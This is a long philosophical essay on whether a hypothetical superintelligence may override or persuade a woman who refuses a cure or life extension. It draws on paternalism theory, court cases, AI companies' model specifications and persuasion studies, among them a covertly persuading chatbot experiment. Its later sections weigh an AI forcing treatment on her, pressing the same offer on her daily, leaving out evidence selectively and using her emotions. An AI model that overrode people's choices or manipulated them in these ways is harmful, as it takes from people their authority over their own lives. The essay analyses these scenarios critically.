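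Another reply to Singer's argument is that she owes something to her later self, who hasn't agreed to anything. The philosopher Paul Schofield defends a view like this. At 85, frail and short of breath, she might well resent what she decided at 70. Since the offer stays open, she could change her mind at any point, although a treatment that only halts aging wouldn't restore the health she had already lost. If she refuses the cure, she will die of her illness and have no later self to resent the decision.

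Immanuel Kant, by contrast, held that some duties to oneself can't be waived. He thought they protect the humanity in each person, which no one may dispose of as she likes. On his view, people who kill themselves to escape misery treat themselves as a mere means to comfort. Someone who refuses the cure because she has had enough of living would come close to doing the same.

Refusing the other two offers is easier to defend in Kant's terms. A duty not to destroy oneself doesn't require living as long as possible. Kant does think people should develop their talents, but he gives them wide latitude in how they do it, and waking up with a better memory may not count as developing anything. He also thinks other people have no right to enforce duties to oneself. A Kantian could therefore tell the woman that she was wronging herself by refusing the cure, but would still have to let her refuse.

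### Effects on other people

Some reasons for compulsion aren't paternalistic. Grill gives the example of laws against drunk driving, which protect everyone else on the road as well as the driver. A government that wanted to make people accept treatment could similarly say it was protecting others. Most of the usual non-paternalistic reasons depend on scarcity.

| Reason for compulsion | In an ordinary hospital | When the offer is free |
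|---|---|---|
| Cost of treatment | Taxpayers or insurers may pay more when a refusal makes an illness worse | Nobody pays |
| Scarce beds and staff | Her long illness may delay other patients | Supply is unlimited |
| Care in old age | Relatives or public services provide it | The superintelligence can provide it |
| Dependent children | They may lose a parent and an income | They may lose a parent |
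| Grief | Her family loses her | Her family loses her, knowing that she could have stayed |

People often defend motorcycle helmet laws by pointing out that the public pays for head injuries. Nobody could use that argument against the woman.

A refusal is harder to leave alone when someone depends on the person refusing. If the woman refusing the cure were 35 and had a two-year-old, the child would still have food, a home and a good school, but would grow up without her. Mill thought that if drinking left a man unable to support his family, society could punish him for failing them, but not for drinking. The woman would be failing to provide care rather than money, but a liberal could still think the child has a claim on her.

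American judges have disagreed about whether parents of young children may refuse blood transfusions. In 1964 a federal appeals judge let a Washington hospital give blood to a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith teaches that God forbids transfusions, partly because she had a seven-month-old child. In 1990 New York's highest court held that a patient with a young child still had the right to refuse blood.

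Even if the child's claim justifies some pressure, it weakens as the child grows up. It is also a weak reason to pressure a parent who refuses life extension, because a healthy 35-year-old who ages normally will probably live until her child is well into middle age.

People still grieve in a rich world, and the free offer may make their grief worse. But parents also grieve when a daughter enters a convent or a son moves to the other side of the world. If grief could justify force, adults would need their families' permission for many of the most important things they do. The woman may owe her husband a patient explanation, and perhaps some time to persuade her, but it is much harder to believe that she owes him another four centuries.

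### What judges have decided

English judges have stated the right to refuse treatment very broadly. In *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson said in the Court of Appeal that a competent adult may refuse even life-saving treatment for rational, irrational or unknown reasons, or for no reason at all. But the court ruled that doctors were entitled to give the patient in that case a blood transfusion she had refused. She was pregnant, had been in a car accident, and refused the transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The court decided that her mother's influence had overridden her will and that she had not properly understood her situation.

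In *Re B* (2002), a patient known as Ms. B was paralyzed from the neck down and wanted her doctors to switch off her ventilator. They had grown fond of her and couldn't bring themselves to do it. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, found Ms. B competent and ruled that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. Ms. B moved to another hospital, where doctors withdrew the ventilator and she died.

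One argument against Ms. B was that she couldn't make an informed choice until she had tried rehabilitation. Butler-Sloss rejected this because patients often have to decide about treatments without first experiencing the results. By the same reasoning, a person can make an informed choice to refuse 500 more years of life without first living them.

The right can also protect people who are unconscious. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld damages of $20,000 against a doctor who had given blood to an unconscious woman, even though she carried a card saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused transfusions. Grill uses a similar example to show that overriding people doesn't always restrict their choices in the usual sense, because an unconscious patient isn't choosing at the time.

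In all these cases, the doctors knew far more about medicine than the patient. The judges asked whether the patient was competent, understood her situation and had made the decision herself, but not whether she was a better judge of her interests than her doctors. The same rule would fit a superintelligence, which would just know more than a doctor.

### What AI companies ask of their models

AI companies now publish documents on how they want their models to treat users' choices. OpenAI reorganized its version, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the additions include principles for strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act.

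Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes the passage closest to the woman's case. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email they may regret, the model can point this out and help them think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Likewise, a prediction that the woman will come to accept life extension would not mean that she has accepted it.

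Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as warning people they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution*, the document it published in January 2026 and uses to shape its Claude models. It says Claude should respect people's choices within their own purview, even when they may harm themselves. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic, and to help them reason for themselves. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all toward its own views could affect society far more than one person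 doing the same.

Leaving such refusals alone isn't a neutral position. Lawfare points out that many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony above individual autonomy. Someone from such a tradition might think the woman's husband and children should have a real say in whether she accepts. Lawfare also reports that Anthropic acknowledges its framework isn't fully neutral.

These rules also express the companies' hopes, and models don't always follow them. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Republicans would add that the companies wrote these protections and can rewrite them. OpenAI sets the limits within which developers and users give instructions, and Anthropic expects to keep revising its document.

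The companies wrote these rules for models that mostly talk and carry out tasks, not for a machine that can halt aging. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes building AI systems that actively help people flourish. Its contributors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a person authorizes a system to help her live up to her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals for her. It compares good guidance to advice from a doctor or lawyer, where the client keeps the final choice.

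They also suggest that models might sometimes resist a short-term preference that conflicts with a user's stated long-term goals. That could apply to a refusal made in a panic, but not to one that fits the woman's settled plans. Laukkonen and colleagues ask, but don't answer, what should happen when an AI's assessment of someone's long-term flourishing sharply conflicts with what she says she wants. They also leave open who has the standing to define flourishing, listing individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates.

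Consented guidance raises another problem when people change their minds. Suppose that at 60 the woman told the superintelligence to treat her at 70 even if she objected. Grill discusses a similar case, in which Odysseus told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas to be let go. Grill calls it an open question when others may hold people to such instructions. Under OpenAI's rule, as Mowshowitz describes it, a user can cancel an earlier instruction by making clear that she means to, so the woman's refusal at 70 would override her earlier instruction. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to make such instructions more binding, at least by making them much harder to cancel.

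## Can the size of the loss justify overriding a refusal?

None of these protections depends on how much a person stands to lose. A patient whom a judge finds competent, informed and free from pressure may refuse two more weeks of life or 50 more years. Hard paternalists think that a large enough loss has to matter. Suppose the superintelligence could permanently halt the 70-year-old's aging with one puff of vapor while she slept. She would feel nothing, the intrusion would last a second, and she would gain 485 years on average. If nobody may do even that, the right to refuse seems to let people lose a great deal.

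### Is it fanatical never to interfere?

Arneson argues in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that the size of the loss can sometimes justify overriding a refusal. Feinberg's *Harm to Self* puts a competent adult's sovereignty over her own life beyond any trade-off, a position Arneson calls "fanaticism". He points out that every right covers some cases where very little is at stake. Property rights protect a spare shirt button. The right not to be shot protects a man who has fallen from a tall building and will hit the ground in two seconds. The right against paternalism covers a seat-belt law as well as a theocracy that dictates how everyone lives. Arneson thinks we should sometimes infringe a right when the intrusion is slight and the person it benefits would gain enormously.

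Arneson also thinks Feinberg gives too much weight to whether a choice is voluntary. Feinberg allows interference when a choice falls just short of being voluntary enough, and forbids it when the choice just meets that standard. But depending on their luck, people can live very well without ever choosing carefully, or choose carefully every time and still ruin their lives. Arneson sees voluntary choice as a tool that often gets people what is good for them, and thinks we should sometimes set it aside.

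Arneson's main example is a young man called Tom who has been disappointed, perhaps by losing a job or a partner, or because someone else adopted a rabbit he wanted from the animal shelter. Tom is neither ill nor deceived, and he knows he will get over it, but he wants to kill himself to show how upset he is. On Feinberg's view, Tom has a right to do so. Arneson thinks this can't be correct, because people have a duty to make something worthwhile of their lives, for themselves or for others. He would consider force only when someone egregiously fails in that duty.

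The 70-year-old who thinks her life is complete is not like Tom, though a woman who refused the cure in a sulk would be a lot like him. If the 70-year-old has brought up children and taught school for 40 years, she has made something of her life, and Arneson says coercion is wrong even for many people who have done less. But whether this protects her depends on whether "waste" is judged by what she has done or by what is available. She has wasted nothing in the first sense, but in the second she is about to use only 15 years out of 500. Arneson also says the duty fades in extreme old age, when infirmity and approaching death leave a person little to do with her time. Life extension would remove both, so her duty might never fade.

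Arneson also argues from fairness. Allowing others to override people's choices takes almost nothing from those who choose well, because nobody needs to override them, while forbidding it means large losses for those who choose badly. He suggests that antipaternalism is an ideology that suits the good choosers. In an ordinary society, bad choices might shorten someone's life by 10 or 20 years. After the free offer, the loss could be centuries, which makes Amodei's worry about people who opt out look much more serious. But the argument applies only to bad choices, so a paternalist still has to show that the woman's refusal is one.

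### Saving people from their own mistakes

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, defends coercion on different grounds. If a man is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it's a sports drink, Conly would pull his arm away, even if he had heard the truth and didn't believe it. Conly thinks many everyday decisions are similar. Smokers have heard the warnings, and probably most of them wish they didn't smoke, but about 20% of American adults were still smoking when the book came out. Since education and taxes hadn't stopped them, Conly would ban cigarettes. Coercion has to meet four conditions:

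1. The activity really does conflict with the person's own long-term goals.
2. Coercion would work.
3. The benefits would be greater than the costs, including the psychological ones.
4. No other method would achieve the goal more efficiently.

The first condition protects the 70-year-old. Conly can't understand why anyone would find it fulfilling to collect license plates, but would leave the collectors alone because that is how they want to spend their time. The 70-year-old wants to grow old and die at about 85, and she can ask to be left alone for the same reason. Conly considered New York's ban on trans fats in restaurants an easy case because nobody particularly wants trans fats, and pastries made with other fats are just as good. The 70-year-old's case is different because the treatment would take away the old age and death she wants.

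Someone who has always meant to accept life extension but can't face the clinic is more like the smokers, and Conly's argument is strong in her case. But a superintelligence that could offer her the treatment in a cup of tea would hardly need to coerce her, so coercion would usually fail the fourth condition.

Conly also responds to the fear that paternalism will let one group rule another. She argues that everyone reasons badly in much the same ways, so no group can claim to be fit to run the others' lives, and that a democratic government can pass laws that protect its own members too. This argument doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which may not share our weaknesses and which nobody elected.

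### Autonomy as one good among others

Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, and many count autonomy as one good result among others. *Introduction*, by Coons and Weber, opens a collection on paternalism and shows why this view can't support a complete ban on paternalism. Force sometimes produces more freedom than it destroys, as when a government refuses to let people sell themselves into slavery. Even someone who cared only about reducing paternalism might forbid people to leave the world's least paternalistic country. Similarly, a person makes far more free choices in 500 years than in 15, so anyone trying to maximize the woman's free choices would have a reason to treat her by force.

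Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, reports that Feinberg retreated from "bold" to "cautious" liberalism in the last volume of his series, two years after *Harm to Self*. He now accepted that a person's own good always counts for something against her liberty, though rarely if ever enough to override it. Feinberg compared this with the fact that a human being weighs more than a mouse, although a very fat mouse might outweigh a very small premature baby. The loss of 485 years might be one of the rare cases in which a person's good outweighs her liberty.

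Pope argues that hard paternalism is justified only if it meets seven conditions. It must aim to protect the person from significant harm. She must either care little about what it stops her from doing, or care a lot but irrationally. There must be no gentler alternative. The interference must be likely to work, prevent more harm than it causes, and restrict her as little as possible. Finally, there must be strong evidence that the other six conditions hold.

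The condition about harm rules out forcing benefits on people, however large the benefits are. Pope compares a person's life to a flight from A to B. A paternalist may stop the plane from crashing, but may not divert it to C just because C is nicer. Pope would therefore object if a poor family forced its daughter to marry a rich prince, even if she later agreed that she was better off. The same reasoning rules out forced enhancement. Life extension is harder to classify, because it isn't clear whether an ordinary death at 85 counts as a crash or as arrival at B.

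| | When force may be justified | A woman who refuses the cure in a sulk | A woman who refuses life extension because 85 years are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arneson | She is egregiously wasting her life | Probably treat her | Leave her alone, unless leaving centuries unused is a waste |
| Conly | Her choice defeats her own goals, and force works, is worth its costs and is the most efficient method | Treat her if she has goals she must live to reach and nothing gentler would do | Leave her alone |
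| Pope | All seven conditions hold | Treat her if the evidence is strong and nothing gentler would work | Leave her alone, unless dying at 85 is a harm and her wish for it is irrational |

### A threshold for force

According to Liberty Matters' *On Market Exchange and the Law in Leoni's Thought* (2019), Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that anyone who wants to make a nation richer by force has to prove that force would produce more wealth and that the extra comfort would outweigh the vexation. People who believe in rights usually require more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes "threshold" views, on which a moral rule holds until the harm from following it passes some level. For example, someone might say that we may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand.

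Applied to the refusals, let *G* be the years a person is expected to gain if someone overrides her, *F* the cost to her of being forced, counted in years, and *T* the threshold. Override is justified when:

*G* − *F* > *T*

Suppose being forced is as bad for her as losing five years. The table shows when the superintelligence could treat her against her will.

| Threshold | The cure (gains 15 years) | Life extension, yearly risk of 1 in 500 (gains 485) | Yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 (gains 4,985) | Yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 (gains 49,985) |
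|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100 years | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 years | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 years | No | No | No | Yes |

A threshold of 100 years would let her refuse the cure and die of her infection at 70, but would not let her refuse life extension and die of old age at 85. Most people would find the opposite easier to accept.

The right-hand columns show a bigger problem. With a fixed threshold, she can lose the right to refuse just because the treatment improves, even if her reasons, her health and her answer stay the same. If a treatment lowers her yearly risk of death to *r*, she gains 1/*r* − 15 years, so the superintelligence may force it on her once *r* is below 1/(*T* + *F* + 15). Any fixed threshold would therefore eliminate the right altogether once treatments became good enough. Even a threshold of a million years would be passed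 when the risk fell to about one in a million.

The encyclopedia credits a related puzzle to the legal philosopher Larry Alexander. If we are one life short of the number that would permit killing an innocent person, it seems we could put one more person in danger and then be permitted to kill. The superintelligence could do something similar more easily. If its treatment fell 50 years short of the threshold, it could improve the treatment within hours and then give it to her despite her refusal.

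### What it costs to keep the right

One way to save the right is to allow no trade-offs. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and an absolutist about refusals would say that no number of years can justify one puff of vapor. We would then have to let Tom kill himself over a rabbit. But absolutism is easier to accept here than in the torture case, because the only person who loses by the rule is the one who invoked it. In the torture case, the people who die because we kept the rule never agreed to it. I think this difference answers the charge of fanaticism well when a refusal is as considered as the 70-year-old's, but poorly when it is as silly as Tom's.

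The threshold could also rise with the stakes. The encyclopedia describes a sliding scale on which more serious wrongs have higher thresholds, so stepping on a baby takes far more to justify than stepping on a snail. Applying this to the refusals requires assuming that forcing 500 years on someone is a worse wrong than forcing 15. That is plausible, but the threshold also has to rise fast enough. If *T* is 90% of *G*, the superintelligence may still override her whenever she would gain more than 50 years. If *T* always equals or exceeds *G*, it may never override her, which again allows no trade-off.

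A threshold that starts low and climbs steeply would do better. With *T* = *G*²/100, the superintelligence would be allowed to force the cure on her but not life extension, which is close to many people's intuitions. But it could then force 15 extra years on her at a time. After 33 treatments, she would have gained 495 years, more than the 485 it was not allowed to force on her at once.

The remaining objection is that autonomy is part of what makes her life good, so a forced good is worth less to her than a chosen one. Arneson agrees that autonomy is a key part of a good life, and that a life spent under other people's orders would not be good for the person living it. But he thinks that forcing her away from disaster can still leave her better off.

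Some goods, such as friendship, clearly lose their value when forced. Years of life seem different, because a woman cured against her will can still choose how to spend the next 15 years. Even if each forced year is worth only a fraction of a chosen one, enough forced years would still be better for her, so discounting them only delays the problem of abundance. Five hundred forced years are better than 15 chosen ones unless that fraction is below 3%. If her yearly risk of death were 1 in 5,000, she could expect about 5,000 years, and the fraction would have to be below 0.3%.

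Ronald Dworkin took the stricter view that nothing can make a person's life better unless she endorses it. On this view, extra years of life forced on a woman would be worthless to her if she never endorsed them. But a superintelligence could also use it to justify treating her now and counting on her endorsement later.

### "You'll be glad I did it"

*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) examines this kind of reasoning. One example is a supposedly true story about an old French clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown was grateful. His father could perhaps have predicted this, since clowning had become the family profession, but being able to predict it didn't give him permission to break a child's legs.

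Howard thinks the father's mistake was to consider only one future. If he had left the boy's legs alone, his son would probably have been glad of that too. Howard thinks we should compare how the person would feel in all the relevant futures. For the enhancement, that comparison may well favor neither choice. The woman may come to love topology and be grateful if the superintelligence forces the enhancement on her, but she may be just as grateful at 80, among her tomatoes, if it leaves her alone.

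Later approval can also be worthless as evidence. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines a drug that makes people choose terribly and feel delighted with their choices. Expecting to be glad afterwards is not a good reason to take it. A procedure that rebuilds the woman's mind might produce gratitude in the same way, even if nobody designed it to. Harman adds that even reasonable approval may not show that the choice was right. A 14-year-old who has a baby will probably love the child and not wish she had waited, even though she should have.

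The cure is a better case for the paternalist, because it doesn't change the patient's values. If she wakes up well and is glad, this suggests that she misjudged what she wanted. But she can't be asked in the future where she dies, so Howard's comparison is one-sided.

Feinberg's simpler reply, as Arneson explains it, is that the present self has authority over the future one, so young people are free to start smoking even if they know older smokers usually regret it. On that view, the woman's gratitude at 170 can't authorize what somebody did to her at 70.

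### Waiting until the last moment

A person who refuses life extension today can usually accept it tomorrow, whereas forced treatment may be impossible to undo. This gives even a committed paternalist a good reason to wait, though how good depends on the treatment.

- With the enhancement, waiting is almost always better. She can accept it at any time while she lives, but once she has had it, the person deciding whether to reverse it will have a different mind.
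- With life extension, each day of waiting costs her about nine days of expected life at first.
- With the cure, she has only days. After that, her refusal is the irreversible choice.

Whether forced life extension is reversible depends on how it works. If one puff of vapor halts aging permanently, she can't go back to growing old and could avoid the extra centuries only by ending her life or dying in an accident. If the treatment needs regular doses, she can stop, but then one forced dose does her little good. To give her the 485 years, the superintelligence would have to keep forcing her for centuries, or until she changed her mind. It's hard to believe that this would take only five years' worth of good from her life.

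Someone might conclude that the superintelligence should honor her refusal while she is in no danger and step in just before she would die. If it watches her health closely enough, she loses almost no years of life by waiting. She also keeps control, and the chance to accept for herself, for as long as possible.

This compromise gives her nothing she wants. She refused in order to have a life that ends at about 85, and the compromise would respect her refusal only until the day it mattered. After the first rescue she could refuse again, but the same argument would justify rescuing her from the next illness and the one after that. A treatment that only halts aging would also leave her as frail as she was when it began, so the superintelligence would have to restore her health by force as well.

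The compromise makes more sense for someone who never quite got around to accepting. But the superintelligence can simply ask her again.

### Compulsory moral enhancement

Some philosophers have defended compulsory enhancement, which might seem to support overriding her refusal. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that it is much easier to harm people than to help them, and that scientific progress gives more and more people the means to kill on a mass scale. Making everyone cleverer, they argued, would increase the danger unless people also became morally better. They concluded that if anyone develops a safe and effective way to improve people's morals, there will be strong reasons to make it compulsory, like education or fluoridated water, because the people who need it most are the least likely to want it.

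Parker Crutchfield went further in 2019, arguing that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be secret too. He treats it as a public health measure and thinks a covert program would promote liberty, equality and even autonomy better than an open one.

The arguments for compulsory moral enhancement rest on danger to other people, so even Mill's liberty principle leaves room for them. They don't apply to a woman who wants to die of old age, or who refuses treatment for an infection nobody can catch. If anything, Persson and Savulescu give us a reason to let her refuse greater mental powers, because she will be less able to build a weapon without them.

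### The all-seeing thief

Bentham noticed that a theft can be efficient, since the thief may value what he steals more than the owner does. He still didn't want courts to acquit efficient thieves, because everyone would then worry about their property, and the worry would do more harm than returning the goods. The legal scholar Boudewijn Bouckaert, writing in Liberty Matters, extends this to a "super-thief" who takes different people's belongings and swaps them whenever both owners would prefer the result. To do this reliably, the thief would need a supernatural ability to see what everyone values. Bouckaert thinks consent reveals what people value in real markets, because they agree to a trade only if they expect to gain from it.

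The economist Peter Leeson replies in *Fetishizing Consent* (Liberty Matters) that such a thief is impossible, but that people can still benefit from things they never agreed to. His example is the law, which makes most people better off even though many it governs never consented to it. That is true, but laws mostly settle how people may treat one another, and the woman's refusal doesn't affect anyone else's rights.

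A superintelligence might come close to being the impossible thief. Suppose it swaps your piano for a neighbor's boat overnight, and you both prefer what you now have. Your consent is no longer needed as evidence that the swap was good for you. Bentham's worry about insecurity remains, because you can't plan a recital if your piano might be gone by morning. But the superintelligence could take your plans into account and wait until after the recital to make the swap.

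Many people would still object that it was their piano. Coons and Weber make a similar observation about paternalism. If opponents of paternalism cared only about its mistakes, they would hope for a breakthrough in psychology that let governments interfere successfully. They generally don't, which suggests that mistakes are not their only objection.

The example of the thief also gives the paternalist less support than it first seems to. The thief makes a swap only when both owners, by their own standards, would prefer what they get. If he looked into the 70-year-old's mind, he would see that she values an ordinary old age more than five extra centuries, so he would not make the swap.

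## When does persuading someone to accept go too far?

The all-seeing thief would respect the 70-year-old's preference for an ordinary old age, but a superintelligence could change that preference first. If it talked to her until she wanted the treatment, it could then treat her without overriding her wishes.

Many people would see nothing wrong with this as long as it gave her only reasons. Mill objected to compulsion but allowed "remonstrating", "reasoning", "persuading" and "entreating", in the words Cholbi quotes. The usual view is that people given only reasons can still make up their own minds, so nobody has wronged them. But Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that giving reasons can be wrong in more situations than philosophers have recognized.

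### Claire and her father

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. In Tsai's main example, Claire has offers from law schools and from philosophy PhD programs, and a month to choose between them. Her father Peter doesn't trust her to think it through. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials, and makes it plain that he wants her to choose law. Tsai thinks this is paternalistic because three things are true together:

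1. Peter acts because he distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good.
2. He conveys that distrust to her.
3. He intrudes on her deliberation, so she can't work through the reasons independently and make the decision fully her own.

Claire is free to ignore Peter's statistics even if all of them are correct. He could have avoided much of the offense by waiting a few weeks or by saying that the decision was hers.

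Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be objectionable but disagrees about why. Harter reads Tsai as objecting that it undermines the value of the person's life, and replies that it is wrong because it goes against that person's will.

Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, objects that Peter's behavior falls short of ideal rational persuasion, which makes it a poor case against the ideal. Bondy also argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is paternalistic toward a person's inquiry, because the persuader interferes with how that person finds things out in order to improve what she believes. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, faults Peter for expecting Claire to respond to his reasons when he won't let her persuade him.

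### The same offer every morning

Suppose the superintelligence offers the woman life extension every day at breakfast. If she lives 15 more years, she will hear the offer about 5,500 times.

Tsai's third condition fits the first mornings best, when she is still thinking and hears each new argument before she has finished considering the last. By the second year she has made up her mind, so the visits intrude on little deliberation unless each one makes her start again. But the distrust becomes more obvious, because asking the same question 400 times shows that whoever is asking doesn't accept her answer.

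On Harter's view, it matters whether she minds. She has no complaint if she enjoys the argument, but if she has asked the superintelligence to stop, its next visit is wrong even if it humbly presents an excellent new point. Harter's view explains the later visits better than Tsai's does, but it may miss some cases, because a woman who is tired of arguing might never ask the superintelligence to stop.

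If a superintelligence visits a woman for the 400th time with nothing new to say, that hardly counts as rational persuasion by Bondy's standard. It could do better by bringing new evidence each day and listening to her replies. But if she wanted a quiet breakfast, she would still have a complaint, and only Harter's account clearly explains it.

Repetition also affects the outcome even when each attempt is weak. If each visit has a chance *q* of getting a yes, whatever happened on earlier days, the chance of at least one yes in *n* visits is:

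1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at one in a thousand, the superintelligence has about a 31% chance of getting her to accept within a year and a 99.6% chance within 15 years. To keep refusing, she has to say no thousands of times, and if the treatment is permanent, she can't reverse it after accepting once in a weak moment.

### From informing to deceiving

Persuaders have several methods, and people object to some much more than others.

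| Method | What the superintelligence might do | When it becomes a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives her the survival figures and answers her questions | When it picks the figures to get a particular answer |
| Arguing | Says why it thinks 500 years would suit her | When it won't listen or won't stop |
| Selecting true evidence | Describes the people who love their long lives and leaves out those who stopped | When she has no reason to expect the omission |
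| Exploiting emotion | Raises the offer on the night of a friend's funeral | When it uses her grief to stop her thinking |
| Deceiving | Tells her that her husband will leave her if she refuses, when he won't | Almost always |

We assume the superintelligence doesn't lie, which rules out the last row. It could still influence people a great deal by selecting what to say. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation". The persuader sincerely believes the conclusion and says only true things, but deliberately leaves out a fact because the listener might take it as evidence for the other side. This counts as rational manipulation only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. A car salesman's silence about a rival model doesn't count, because the customer knows he will praise his own car.

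Suppose a few people who accepted life extension gave it up after 40 years and said they were relieved to be growing old. The superintelligence has studied the woman and is sure she wouldn't feel as they did. It thinks hearing about them would mislead her, so it leaves them out. Breakey would say that leaving them out disrespects her as a thinker and as someone in charge of her own life. It also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because the omission works only if she doesn't know about it.

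A persuader who is short of time can reasonably stick to the most important points. Breakey notes that this excuse no longer applies in long or repeated conversations. A superintelligence that talked with someone every day could not use it for long.

Emotional appeals are harder to judge. If she refuses, her husband may be a widower for more than four centuries. Telling her this isn't manipulative just because it makes her cry, since her sadness is a response to something that matters to her decision. Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* describes a subtler problem. People often keep their political beliefs for personal reasons, such as staying close to friends or thinking well of themselves, while seeing those beliefs as proof of their good judgment. A persuader can ignore the personal reasons, which is insensitive, point them out, which is insulting, or quietly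 appeal to them, which treats them as "psychological puppet strings".

Marshall says the argument also covers some religious disputes, and it seems to cover the woman's belief that 85 years are enough. The belief may make death less frightening and connect her to friends who are also refusing. The superintelligence could ignore this and recite survival figures, or tell her she is just scared. Or it could arrange for her to meet charming 300-year-olds, so that she no longer needs her old friends' approval. Arranging these meetings would probably work best, and it would give her the most reason for resentment if she found out.

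### Which feature makes influence manipulative?

*Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) charts philosophers' disagreement about when persuasion becomes manipulation. On one common account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. On another, it tricks her into a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the facts. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them.

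A third view, associated with *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, is that manipulation is hidden influence. A fourth is that it includes pressure short of a threat, such as nagging or sulking. Michael Klenk has also proposed that manipulators are careless, in that they don't mind whether their methods help the other person see her reasons, as long as she does what they want.

The daily breakfast offer is open, truthful and full of reasons, so it isn't manipulative on the first three accounts. It is manipulative on the fourth if she feels she can get some peace only by saying yes. Leaving out the people who gave up the treatment is manipulative if manipulation means hidden influence. It is a borderline case if manipulation means trickery, since the superintelligence is trying to lead her to a belief it thinks is true. On Klenk's proposal, we would have to ask whether the superintelligence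 would keep using a method that won her agreement but left her understanding nothing.

### How persuasive is AI already?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

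The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further still. The AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

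The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell who was making things up.

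Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people in which neither AI nor human advice changed how participants divided a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Hackenburg's AI had instructions to raise donations, which may explain some of the difference.

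A field experiment suggests that people are much safer from persuasion when nobody makes them sit through the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

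Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over to the real world. But the superintelligence that comes to breakfast can raise the topic itself, so its visits resemble the open conversation repeated every day.

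These numbers are only a rough guide to the woman's case. People lose little or nothing by changing their minds about a policy or giving away 21 pence. Her view of a complete life may be decades old and tied to her faith or her marriage, which should make it harder to change. On the other hand, the AI models in these experiments fell far short of a superintelligence.

### Vaccines and other medical choices

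Medical trials come closer to her decision, and their results are more modest. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 2,671 parents of girls in 180 Chinese middle school classes. HPV is the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, and most of these families would have had to pay for the vaccine. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the classes with a chatbot had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other classes.

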